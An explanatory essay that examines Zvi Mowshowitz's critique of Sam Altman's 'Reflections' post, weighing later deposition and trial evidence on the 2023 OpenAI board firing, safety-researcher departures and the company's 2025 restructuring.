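# Zvi Mowshowitz's critique of Sam Altman's "Reflections"

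## What did Altman write, and what was Mowshowitz answering?

*Reflections* is a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He published it on 5 January 2025, a little over a year after OpenAI's board fired him and then took him back. The post gives his view of that episode and of the company's first nine years. He also says that OpenAI knows how to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) and is starting to aim beyond it. AGI here means AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

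Zvi Mowshowitz, an American writer on AI, replied the same week in *OpenAI #10: Reflections*. He also responded to an interview Altman had just given Bloomberg, which contained the statements that angered Mowshowitz most.

### The two authors

Altman founded OpenAI in 2015 with Elon Musk, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and nine others. He was president of Y Combinator, a startup incubator, before he became OpenAI's chief executive in 2019.

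Mowshowitz once played the card game Magic: The Gathering professionally and later worked at the trading firm Jane Street. On his blog, *Don't Worry About the Vase*, he publishes a long AI update and several other posts every week. He regularly covers existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. He calls himself a journalist, but he tells his readers that he writes fast and cannot check every fact. He also shortens quotations, usually without marking the cuts. His extracts from *Reflections* keep Altman's wording, but his quotations from the interview call for some care.

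Mowshowitz had followed the firing from the start. In *OpenAI: Facts from a Weekend* (2023), written while the outcome was still open, he called the board's attempt to remove Altman "massively botched". He also credited Altman with taking existential risk seriously, and wrote that the story had no villains. Within days he had taken the harder view that this was a fight over control of the board and that Altman had started it.

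### Who could fire Altman

OpenAI began as a charity. By 2019 it had concluded that it needed billions of dollars, mostly for computing power, so it set up a subsidiary that could take investors' money. OpenAI (2019) described this as a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, and anything above it would go to the charity. For the first investors, the limit was 100 times what they had put in.

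The charity's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors and employees signed agreements that put the company's charter ahead of their financial stake, even if they lost all of it. Only a minority of directors could hold a stake, and those directors had no vote where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. So although Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI by 2023, the directors owed their duty to the mission, not to Microsoft.

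The board's main power was to hire and dismiss the chief executive. Its bylaws also let a majority of directors remove any other director without notice. In November 2023 there were six:

- Altman himself
- Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and the board's chairman
- Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist
- Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora
- Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur
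- Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology

Three other seats were empty, and Altman and the board had been quarrelling over who should fill them. Four votes made a majority. (The structure has since changed: according to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, still under the charity's control.)

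### The Battle of the Board

Mowshowitz calls what followed the Battle of the Board. Much of the detail comes from the Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI's crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*, a reprint of a New York Times reconstruction based on interviews with more than 25 people.

On Thursday 16 November, Sutskever and the three outside directors held a 15-minute video call and voted, one by one, to dismiss Altman. They told him by video at about noon on Friday, while he was in a Las Vegas hotel. They immediately published a statement, OpenAI (2023), in which they wrote that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board's work. They gave no example. They appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company within hours.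 According to Mowshowitz, Microsoft had one minute's warning.

That afternoon the directors told about 15 OpenAI executives that Altman had lied to the board, but said they could not elaborate for legal reasons. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered that it could not be the directors' duty to let the company die. Toner replied, "The destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission."

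On Saturday morning D'Angelo and McCauley phoned Altman and asked him to help steady the company, and talks about his return began. The directors wanted new board members who could restrain him. They began looking for a second interim chief executive in case the talks failed. More than two dozen of Altman's supporters gathered at his house to lobby for him.

By Sunday Altman's side was confident enough to demand that the board resign by 10 a.m., or everyone would leave. (Mowshowitz's list, compiled at the time, instead gives two deadlines, 5 p.m. Pacific time on Saturday and on Sunday.) That afternoon Chang, Ludlow and colleagues (2023) reported an impasse over the makeup and role of the board. The two sides also disagreed about whether Altman should rejoin it and whether a law firm should review his conduct. In the evening the directors told Murati that they were replacing her with Emmett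 Shear, a founder of the streaming service Twitch who advocated developing AI slowly. Shortly before midnight Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that he was hiring Altman and Brockman.

The staff letter came out on Monday 20 November. Its signatories told the directors they were not competent to oversee OpenAI. They said they might resign and follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft, which had promised jobs for all of them, unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. When Mowshowitz copied out the text, 505 of about 770 employees had signed, and the number later passed 700. Sutskever, who had voted for Altman's dismissal four days earlier, also signed and wrote that he deeply regretted his part.

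The parties reached a deal late on Tuesday. D'Angelo proposed Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, as a director. Altman then gave up his demand for a board seat and accepted an independent investigation. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became chairman of a three-man board with Summers and D'Angelo, while Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left. Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI's CEO* that Altman's return became official on 29 November. In a message OpenAI published with the news, Taylor promised a larger and more varied board, a review of the events and a better governance structure.

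### What Altman claimed in *Reflections*

In *Reflections*, published fourteen months after the firing, Altman describes being fired on a surprise video call in his hotel room, with a public announcement as soon as he hung up. He calls the event "a big failure of governance by well-meaning people, myself included". He wishes he had done some things differently but doesn't name any. He writes that nobody on his side could get satisfactory answers about what had happened or why. The post doesn't mention the board's stated reason, that he had not been consistently candid.

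Altman writes that the episode taught him the value of a board with "diverse viewpoints and broad experience". He thanks the people who helped to build "a stronger system of governance for OpenAI", but does not describe that system. In a long footnote, he gives warmer and more specific thanks to two allies from those days, the investor Ron Conway and Airbnb's chief executive Brian Chesky. He is fairly sure OpenAI would have fallen apart without them.

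Altman treats the departure of colleagues as a consequence of growth. He argues that startups usually lose people at each new level of scale, and that OpenAI's numbers rise by orders of magnitude every few months. He also says that interests diverge, some people leave to compete, and a company in the lead attracts attacks. He names nobody, but *Time*, in its report on the post that week, listed Sutskever, Murati and Alec Radford, a leading researcher on the GPT models, among those who had left since the end of 2023. Altman writes that OpenAI's vision will stay the same while its tactics change. In the early days, its founders did not expect to need a product business or so much capital.

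Altman says little about safety. He writes that he is proud of OpenAI's record and committed to "continuing to advance our thinking on safety and benefits sharing". He thinks the best way to make an AI system safe is to release it "iteratively and gradually", which OpenAI calls iterative deployment, so that society has time to adapt and the company can learn from use. He also wants OpenAI to lead the world in research on safety and alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend, and he wants experience with real products to guide that research. Mowshowitz quotes the passage on gradual release and research as if it were everything in the post about safety. He omits the sentence before it, which contains a general commitment to safety but no plan.

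Altman's claim that OpenAI is "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" drew the most attention. The strength of that claim depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's traditional definition, as quoted in *Time*, is "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". In February 2025 Altman called AGI "a weakly defined term" and offered a looser definition, a system that handles increasingly complex problems in many fields about as well as a human. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI financially, as a system that could generate the maximum profits due to the earliest investors, which was then $100 billion. Altman gives no date for AGI in *Reflections*. His nearest forecast is that in 2025 the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks without a person directing each step, "may" join the workforce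 and materially change what companies produce.

Altman also writes that OpenAI is beginning to aim beyond AGI, at superintelligence. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher whose 2014 book popularized the term, uses it for any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in nearly every domain. Altman hopes that such systems would speed up scientific discovery far beyond what people could manage alone, and so bring much greater prosperity. He grants that this sounds like science fiction, but expects everyone to see within a few years how important it is "to act with great care". He concludes that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company".

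### What came from the interview

Most of the statements about the firing that Mowshowitz disputes are not in *Reflections*. In the post, Altman is conciliatory and describes the old directors as well-meaning. In the interview, as Mowshowitz quotes it, he accuses them of "real deception" over Shear's appointment and complains of an old board member "leaking fake news to the press". He also says that he had tried to get several directors off the board, and that he had at first refused to return unless all of them quit.

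In the interview, Altman also recalls that the pitch to early recruits was "just come build AGI". Asked whether his sense of the dangers had changed, he says that the long-term risks are real and that the only appropriate way to address them is to "ship product and learn". Mowshowitz relies mainly on the post when he discusses governance, staff departures and the plan to build superintelligence.

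### Where Mowshowitz agrees

Mowshowitz opens his reply by calling Altman's passage on the firing "about as good a statement as one could expect Altman to make", and he mostly appreciates its aim. But in the same paragraph he rejects the claim of stronger governance and says that Altman knows more about what happened than he admits.

Mowshowitz is warmer about what Altman told Bloomberg about the old board. Altman brought up Toner's remark about destroying the company, which people had mocked her for, and called it "what courage of convictions actually looks like". He disagreed with everything the directors had concluded and done, but he thought they had acted from a "misplaced but genuine conviction" about the danger of AGI going wrong. Mowshowitz calls this an excellent statement. Altman was therefore accusing the directors of deception in the negotiations after they fired him, not of bad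 faith in the firing itself.

Mowshowitz also liked Altman's answer about Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, was now suing it, and had gained influence with the incoming Trump administration. Altman expected more lawsuits but did not think Musk would use political power against a business rival, though he said he might be wrong. When Altman said that parts of OpenAI's original conception had not worked, including its structure, Mowshowitz replied that he could not argue with that, but added pointedly that the nonprofit structure had not worked for Altman.

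Mowshowitz also makes concessions within his objections. He accepts that a company growing so fast was bound to lose some people, and that "build AGI" was a powerful pitch to recruits. He thinks Altman's plan for gradual release falls well short, but he guessed that the policy had so far done more good than harm for safety.

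## Was Altman's account of his firing candid?

When Altman spoke to Bloomberg, the public had seen very little of the board's evidence. Most of it came out later through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, in sworn depositions from the main participants in 2025 and jury trial testimony from many of them in spring 2026. This evidence favors Mowshowitz on most of the disputed points. The exception is the appointment of Emmett Shear, where Altman has a better case than Mowshowitz allowed.

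### The appointment of Shear

Altman told Bloomberg that the directors kept assuring him all weekend that he was coming back. They said they were only waiting for legal advice and that the papers were being drafted. Then on Sunday night they announced Shear's appointment. Altman called this "real deception".

Mowshowitz replied that Altman had left out his own part in it. Altman's side had set public deadlines and demanded that the whole board resign. The directors could not meet those terms and faced the company's collapse, so they chose a temporary chief executive willing to help Altman return. Mowshowitz says that they "very much still had the intention of bringing Altman back" and that Altman knows this.

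Mowshowitz is right about the pressure. The deadlines were public, and the talks had stalled hours before the announcement. But he goes too far when he writes that Altman pretends none of this happened. In the interview, Altman admits demanding that every director quit and says he wishes he had handled it differently, though he leaves out the deadlines.

Mowshowitz's claim about the board's intentions is much weaker. The trial exhibits included 78 text messages that Altman and Murati, then the interim chief executive, exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. As Field (2026) reported in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, Murati told Altman that the directors had gone through their complaints about him with her and explained "why you can't be ceo". Altman asked why, in that case, they had been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". Murati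 didn't dispute that they had. She answered that they wanted a new chief executive in place that night, a "rando twitch guy". She also told him that the directors didn't care if everyone quit, so long as Altman did not have his "hand on agi". (Field puts part of the exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, but in these messages Shear's appointment is still to come, so they probably date from Sunday evening.)

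That Sunday, the board was just as firm in its own statement, standing by the firing as "the only path" to defend OpenAI's mission. Field and Lopatto (2026) reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog of the trial, that Toner testified the board had also discussed merging with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff, and making Anthropic's Dario Amodei chief executive of OpenAI. She thought it "an option worth considering". Sutskever recalled in his deposition that Toner was the director who most supported the idea and that it died quickly. In a follow-up post in November 2025, Mowshowitz wrote that Toner rejects Sutskever's version and that he believes her. But even by her own testimony, the directors were considering an OpenAI without Altman in charge.

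This still doesn't prove deception. Murati was relaying other people's views, and she hoped Microsoft's Satya Nadella could undo the board's decision. The directors may also have disagreed with one another. Altman texted her that D'Angelo was "trying to get the board to agree to a configuration", and that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo it wouldn't work. So at least one director was probably still negotiating in earnest. The same message is awkward for Altman, because he can hardly have thought his return was nearly settled if he had just turned down D'Angelo's terms. But his question to Murati suggests that he felt misled that night and did not invent the grievance later.

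### The attempts to remove directors

When Bloomberg asked what the board had meant by "not consistently candid", Altman cited problems with "various board members" over conflicts of interest and other behavior. He conceded that these directors "were not happy" with how he had tried to remove them. He denied doing anything "sneaky" and said that, at most, he had been moving fast and the board hadn't understood the full picture.

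Mowshowitz thanked Altman for admitting that Toner was not the only target, and asked what Altman had done to make the directors unhappy. He thought Altman had probably lied to directors about one another to engineer a majority, and he considered this the main reason for the firing.

The best evidence concerns an article Toner published in October 2023, which criticized OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembers it, praised Anthropic. In March 2025, Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal* published the first detailed account of what followed, which Mowshowitz went through point by point in *OpenAI #12*. By Hagey's account, Altman told Sutskever that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board because of the article, but McCauley had not said this.

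This mattered because removing a director took four of the board's six votes. Altman had an ally in Brockman, and Sutskever was open to removing Toner. He said in his deposition that he had thought the article "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director, and that at one point he supported removing Toner or asking her to leave. McCauley would have been the fourth vote. If Sutskever believed that she had already decided in favor, he had reason to think the removal would almost certainly pass.

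In a deposition extract published in Heath (2026), *'Sideshow' concerns and billionaire dreams*, a lawyer asked McCauley whether Altman's misrepresentation of her view of Toner was one of the incidents behind the firing, and she said yes. But she can only testify that she never said what Altman allegedly attributed to her. The evidence that he attributed it to her comes from Sutskever. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about his conversation with Altman about Toner's seat, he said he didn't remember the specifics, so the two men may have misunderstood each other. But the directors discovered the discrepancy within weeks, when the conversation was still fresh.

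Toner also described an earlier attempt to remove D'Angelo from the board. His company, Quora, had a product called Poe that ran on language models from OpenAI and its competitors. The board had recently agreed that a conflict of interest should disqualify a director only if the director was closely involved with a company training its own advanced models, and Quora wasn't training any. Yet in April 2023 Altman emailed the board to say that D'Angelo's conflict had grown too large and that he seemed to need to step down. When Toner objected, Brockman said instead that D'Angelo's being both a customer and a director was confusing the staff. Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo first. She later learned that Altman had either never had that conversation or had only complained that Poe used Anthropic's models. She concluded that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to remove D'Angelo because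 he had begun to oversee the company more actively.

Her view of their motive is an inference, and Altman made this proposal openly, by email to the whole board. He was also open about another plan that troubled her, which was to give several hundred thousand dollars to the campaign of Will Hurd, a politician he still expected to rejoin the board. He dropped the idea when three directors objected. But if the directors are right about the McCauley episode, Altman privately told one of them something false about another, and "sneaky" is a fair word for that.

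### ChatGPT and the startup fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Altman told Bloomberg that he had "a different memory and interpretation" of the complaint that he never told the board about the release, but agreed that he hadn't presented it as "a huge deal". Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and colleagues reported on the same live blog that she wasn't surprised, because she was used to the board knowing little. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, remembered more alarm. She testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication" (Khaleej Times, 2026, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*). Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, so her testimony alone might not be strong evidence, but she and Toner agree that the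 board wasn't told beforehand.

Mowshowitz regards Altman's failure to tell the directors about the ChatGPT launch as one lapse among many. But he points out that Altman told Bloomberg he had expected ChatGPT to go well, and had "forced" colleagues to ship it when they thought it wasn't ready. If so, Altman knew he was overruling his staff on a product he had high hopes for, so he had good reason to tell the directors.

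The startup fund is a clearer failure to disclose. Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*. He was on the board as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. The board found out about his ownership by accident, as Toner explained in the deposition extracts that Heath published. Some founders and investors at a dinner questioned D'Angelo about the fund's structure, he emailed the board to ask about it, and the replies revealed that Altman owned it.

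At the trial, Altman said he had never received any money from the fund, and no testimony contradicts him. According to Lopatto and Field, he said he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI shares, and anyone else in the role would have caused tax problems. That may well be why he held the fund, but it doesn't explain why the directors had to hear about it from D'Angelo's dinner companions. Mowshowitz had called the explanation Altman gave Bloomberg "at best rather disingenuous".

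### Who spread "fake news"?

When Altman complained to Bloomberg about a former director leaking "fake news", he didn't say which director or which story. The best-known public accusation by then was Toner's. Fortune (2024) reported that she told a podcast in May 2024 that for years Altman had withheld information from the board, misrepresented what was happening at the company and in some cases lied outright. If Altman meant this accusation, the "fake news" label is now harder to defend, because she and McCauley have since repeated its substance under oath.

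Mowshowitz made the same charge against Altman, writing that he and his allies had "clearly worked hard to successfully spread fake news during the crisis" and had placed it in several major outlets. He gives no example of a false story, and much of what he describes is threats to wreck the company if the board didn't give in, rather than false news. The threats are well documented. He also calls them a bluff, which nobody can now check. Most of the staff had signed the letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, and Altman testified that he was tempted to go there himself.

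Two pieces of later evidence partly support Mowshowitz. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported McCauley's testimony that she and other directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." This account is secondhand, and the calls were to employees, not the press. Also, according to a headline in The Information, an internal OpenAI memo from the morning after the firing attributed Altman's removal to a "breakdown in communication" and not to "malfeasance". The day before, the directors had told OpenAI's executives that Altman had lied to them. A much milder version of events had therefore reached the press within a day, but nothing connects Altman himself to the memo.

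In *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz made a more specific accusation, that Altman's allies, along with people hostile to anyone worried about AI, had spread a false story that effective altruists were behind the firing. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about existential risk from AI. Sutskever's testimony that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year is good evidence that the story is at least badly incomplete, but the post doesn't show who spread it.

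### How many independent witnesses are there?

The accusations against Altman came from fewer people than the number of documents suggests. Shortly before the firing, Sutskever sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. In his deposition of October 2025, he said that most or all of the screenshots in it came from Murati. She was also his only source for the claim that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar conduct, which he traced in the memo to a conversation she had had with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it or spoke to the other people he named as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He had believed Murati completely, and told the lawyers that he has since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

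The directors did little to make up for this. According to Field and Lopatto, Toner testified that the board did not hear from Altman or Brockman before acting and did not look at their personnel files. Sutskever had deliberately kept the memo from Altman because he believed Altman would "find a way to make [the discussions about him] disappear". Sutskever now thinks the board was inexperienced and rushed the process.

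Murati's testimony and Sutskever's memo should therefore count largely as one source. Hagey's article may overlap with them too. Mowshowitz guessed from its content and timing that Murati had spoken to Hagey, though he said he had no inside knowledge. But Field describes a document from September 2022, apparently shared with Altman himself, in which Murati told him that constant panic was creating "chaos and churn", so she didn't think up her complaints for the board. Much of the case also never depended on her. McCauley knew what she herself had and hadn't said about Toner, and the directors knew what Altman had told them about ChatGPT and the fund. Sutskever also had his own grievance, that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run.

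Nearly all of these people had something at stake. Toner and McCauley were defending a decision that had cost them their seats, and Murati now runs a competing startup. Sutskever also has his own company, but when he gave his deposition he still owned OpenAI shares and thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. At the trial he nonetheless confirmed what he had written in the memo. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that Sutskever said he changed sides in 2023 to save the company from destruction. Murati gave much the same reason for wanting Altman back, and neither said the accusations had turned out to be wrong.

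### Altman's defense

Altman answered the accusations on the witness stand on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked whether he always told the truth, and Altman replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." When Molo asked whether he had misled people in business, he said, "I do not think so," according to the German broadcaster DW. He spoke of "misunderstandings" with the directors when discussing his firing. "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, according to the television station KEYT.

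Molo spent more than ten minutes on people who had called Altman a liar. He also brought up an investigation by Ronan Farrow that *The New Yorker* had published in April, and told Altman it "basically calls you dishonest". OpenAI's lawyers objected, and the judge told Molo to move on. The jury never decided whether Altman was honest, because it found that Musk had sued too late.

The fullest defense of Altman's character came from Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment. After Sutskever's deposition became public, Achiam wrote that Altman deserved criticism like any important leader, but that it hurt to see what "tawdry, extreme stuff" people would believe about him. He predicted that history would show Altman to be "no more flawed than anyone, more virtuous than most". Achiam has known OpenAI since 2017 and had recently criticized its legal tactics, so he isn't simply a loyalist.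 But Lopatto and Field reported from his cross-examination that he holds millions of dollars in OpenAI shares and has sold more than $10 million worth. Mowshowitz quoted Achiam at length in the November post and partly agreed, saying he would not swap Altman for an average replacement. But he thought Altman had a severe problem with lying and manipulation, even by the standards of other chief executives.

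Altman's best evidence ought to be the review by WilmerHale, the law firm that the new board's special committee hired after his return. The firm concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal". That finding is narrow, since a board may dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts even when it isn't obliged to. It is also hard to assess because, critics complain, the firm produced no written report. Zilis testified that her biggest worry about the aftermath was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Mowshowitz says Altman swept the investigation under the rug. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of the two directors in charge, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers. McCauley had doubts about Taylor, whom Altman had earlier proposed for the board. She recalled that Taylor may have raised his long acquaintance with Altman as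 a concern.

### Was the firing about safety?

Mowshowitz has insisted since 2023 that Altman's account mostly wasn't candid. He says the directors fired Altman over "ordinary business issues", chiefly lying and bad management, and that Altman's allies later blamed people worried about AI risk. Murati's testimony, in which she called her criticism of Altman "completely management related", seems to support this.

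One of Murati's main examples involved the deployment safety board that OpenAI shared with Microsoft, which was supposed to review new models for risk before their release. Murati testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go through the board. She then checked with Jason Kwon, who had been OpenAI's general counsel. The Verge (2026) reported that when she was asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said, "No." Sutskever included the episode in his memo but admitted that he didn't know whether the model had eventually gone through the review.

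In a similar case in the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" additions to GPT-4, and Toner later discovered that it had approved only one. He also failed to tell them that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 in India without the safety board's approval. McCauley confirmed in her deposition that all three incidents contributed to the firing. A fourth factor was the board's failure to agree on a new director with expertise in AI safety. The directors had discussed several researchers, including Paul Christiano and Ajeya Cotra, but Toner testified that Altman stalled and generally proposed people with startup experience instead. Of the six issues that lawyers put to McCauley, only the ChatGPT launch and the remark about Toner had no direct connection to safety oversight.

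Mowshowitz is right in one important respect. No director has testified that the board fired Altman because it thought a particular model was dangerous, and Toner has denied that a technical advance frightened them. But "ordinary business issues" does not describe a chief executive giving false information about safety reviews to the people responsible for overseeing them. McCauley testified that the directors were losing confidence in their ability to supervise the company just as the stakes for safety "were going to get a lot higher".

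## Did OpenAI keep its founding promises and build stronger governance?

### The founding pitch

Altman says the pitch "just come build AGI" worked on early recruits because the idea was so heretical that it put off 99% of people and left only the talented, original thinkers. Mowshowitz accuses him of rewriting history and says recruits also heard that OpenAI would build AGI safely, that it was a nonprofit, and that Google DeepMind could not be trusted to build it first.

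OpenAI's founding announcement of December 2015 is a good test of whether it kept its promises, because the announcement was written for recruits. Three days before it came out, Musk told Altman that its whole point was "to attract top talent". In it, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote that OpenAI would try to benefit humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". They didn't use the term AGI, but they wanted a leading research institution to put "a good outcome for all over its own self-interest" when human-level AI came within reach. Altman's own draft of the opening also presented the lack of financial obligations as an advantage.

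The announcement gave less space to safety. The authors warned that human-level AI could badly damage society "if built or used incorrectly", and they wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". Conn (2015), in *OpenAI Announced*, copied that wording from the press release on the day it came out. The version now on OpenAI's website (OpenAI, 2015) leaves out "safely".

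The emails released in Musk's lawsuit have much more about safety and Google. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". A month later he wrote that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In November he proposed a bylaw, to be mentioned in researchers' contracts, that would require the board to approve the release of any technology that might endanger humanity. On the day OpenAI was announced, he heard that DeepMind was about to make the recruits huge counteroffers. He then told Musk that the recruits were in high spirits and saying DeepMind didn't have "'do the right thing' on their side". So Altman knew at the time that the mission was helping him recruit.

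People who joined later also had the Charter, which OpenAI published in 2018. In it, OpenAI says its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". It also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, and to help that project instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years.

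In private, the founders were less firm about some of these promises. Before the launch, Musk suggested that an ordinary company with a parallel nonprofit might be better. In January 2016 Sutskever wrote that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment for the time being, but that it would be "totally OK to not share the science" later. By July 2017 Brockman was sketching a plan for OpenAI to become a for-profit the following year. But recruits heard the public promises, which Mowshowitz describes more accurately than Altman does.

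OpenAI has also changed the official wording of its mission. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, compared OpenAI's tax filings and found that the 2024 filing was the first not to mention safety. The 2023 mission was still to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". The omission is less serious than it looks, because the new wording, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", closely follows the Charter. The 2024 filing also dropped the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return, which matters more because it matches the changes OpenAI was making to its structure.

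### Who left

Altman explains the departures mostly by OpenAI's growth. Mowshowitz objects that this ignores who left, which was nearly every senior safety researcher, cofounders included.

Most of the departures he means came in 2024. William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo resigned early in the year, and OpenAI reportedly fired Leopold Aschenbrenner for leaking information. Sutskever resigned in May, and Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Leike followed immediately. The two had led the Superalignment team, which worked on ways to control superintelligence. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and OpenAI dissolved the team that month. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, listed eight more people who had left by August, including cofounder John Schulman.

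In October 2024 Miles Brundage left OpenAI and said it was disbanding the AGI Readiness team he had led. According to Fortune (2024), the team's members moved to other teams. One policy researcher who then resigned told colleagues she could no longer see a place at OpenAI for her kind of work. In September 2024 OpenAI had set up a mission alignment team under Joshua Achiam to promote its stated mission. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported in early 2026 that the company had disbanded that team too and moved its seven employees elsewhere, with Achiam becoming "chief futurist".

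The best-known figure for the losses comes from Kokotajlo, who told Goldman that about 30 people had been working on AGI safety and only about 16 were left by August 2024. This is one critic's estimate, and it leaves out people who worked on the safety of existing products. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its safety record, but gave no competing number.

If Kokotajlo is roughly right, the team shrank by almost half while the company more than doubled in size, so growth can't be the explanation. According to Obsolete's *End of an Era*, OpenAI went from about 770 employees at the time of the firing to 1,700 a year later. A fast-growing company replaces the people it loses, and a team it values should grow along with it.

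Altman's other explanations, that interests diverge and that some people leave to compete, fit better. Sutskever founded a rival company, and Leike and Schulman went to Anthropic. But Leike said he left because OpenAI was neglecting safety, so in his case "interests diverged" is a milder description of what Mowshowitz is complaining about.

Mowshowitz overstates his case in *OpenAI #12*, where he calls the departures an "ideological purge" and says Altman's opponents were "shown the door". Aschenbrenner is the only person named above whom OpenAI reportedly fired. Kokotajlo, a critic of the company, said the exits weren't coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He added that some of the remaining Superalignment staff had moved to teams where they could do similar work. Mowshowitz also says OpenAI still has many excellent people working on alignment. The evidence points to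 a loss of confidence among the people who had thought hardest about the risks, and Altman's post doesn't address that loss.

### What is the power to fire worth?

The board has improved by Altman's standard of varied views and broad experience. OpenAI now lists eight directors, including Paul Nakasone, a retired general who once ran the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University who works on AI security. Bret Taylor is still the chairman, D'Angelo is still a director, and Altman has his seat back.

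Mowshowitz instead judges governance by whether the board could remove Altman if it had to. Altman used to reassure people that it could, but in *OpenAI #12*, Mowshowitz replies that this now means "very little" in practice.

In 2023 the directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but most of OpenAI's value was in its staff, and more than 700 of them threatened to leave for Microsoft. If the directors had held out, they might have kept control of a company with hardly anyone in it. Sutskever and Brockman had misjudged this danger in 2017, when they were negotiating with Musk over control of a for-profit OpenAI. Musk had told them that their ability to leave was their greatest power. They disagreed, because a company on track to AGI would be "much more important than any individual", but they were thinking of a few founders leaving rather than hundreds of employees.

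The power still has some value. The directors never showed the staff their evidence, which Mowshowitz calls their "fatal mistake", and at least one person who signed the letter told Obsolete's reporter that they later changed their mind. A board that explained itself and had a successor ready might have kept enough of the staff to survive. The new directors could do both, but they would also have to resist investors with far more money at stake.

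Investors had gained another kind of leverage by then. Gioino reports that the $6.6 billion OpenAI raised in late 2024 would turn into debt unless the company restructured. A year later, according to SiliconANGLE's *Newly completed OpenAI restructuring gives Microsoft $135B stake* (2025), $22.5 billion from the Japanese investor SoftBank also depended on completing the restructuring. So the board could not keep the old structure without putting a great deal of money at risk.

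### A normal company?

When Altman wrote that OpenAI "cannot be a normal company", Mowshowitz answered that Altman was trying to turn it into one. Mowshowitz had good grounds, because in December 2024, days before *Reflections*, OpenAI had announced a plan to let a public benefit corporation run the whole business while the charity worked on health care, education and science. A public benefit corporation must weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests, but under this plan the charity would have been only a minority shareholder.

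The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, had the power to challenge this. In Delaware the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits "engagement and prompting" by the two offices for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to keep the charity in control. OpenAI completed the revised restructuring that October.

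Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), from a campaign that had opposed the original plan, compares the three arrangements. Its main findings were:

| | 2019 to 2025 | Plan of December 2024 | Result in October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the mission come before profit? | Yes | No | On safety and security only |
| What does the charity control? | The whole business | Nothing beyond its shares | Appointment of directors, and safety and security decisions |
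| Does the charity govern AGI once it exists? | Yes | No | No |
| What is the charity's financial share? | About 2%, plus all profits above the investors' caps | Reportedly about $30 billion | 26%, plus a warrant |

When the deal closed, the charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation also has a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Control of the company comes from a special class of stock that only the Foundation holds, not from ordinary shares, so Gioino mistakenly treats the other 74% as control that the charity gave up.

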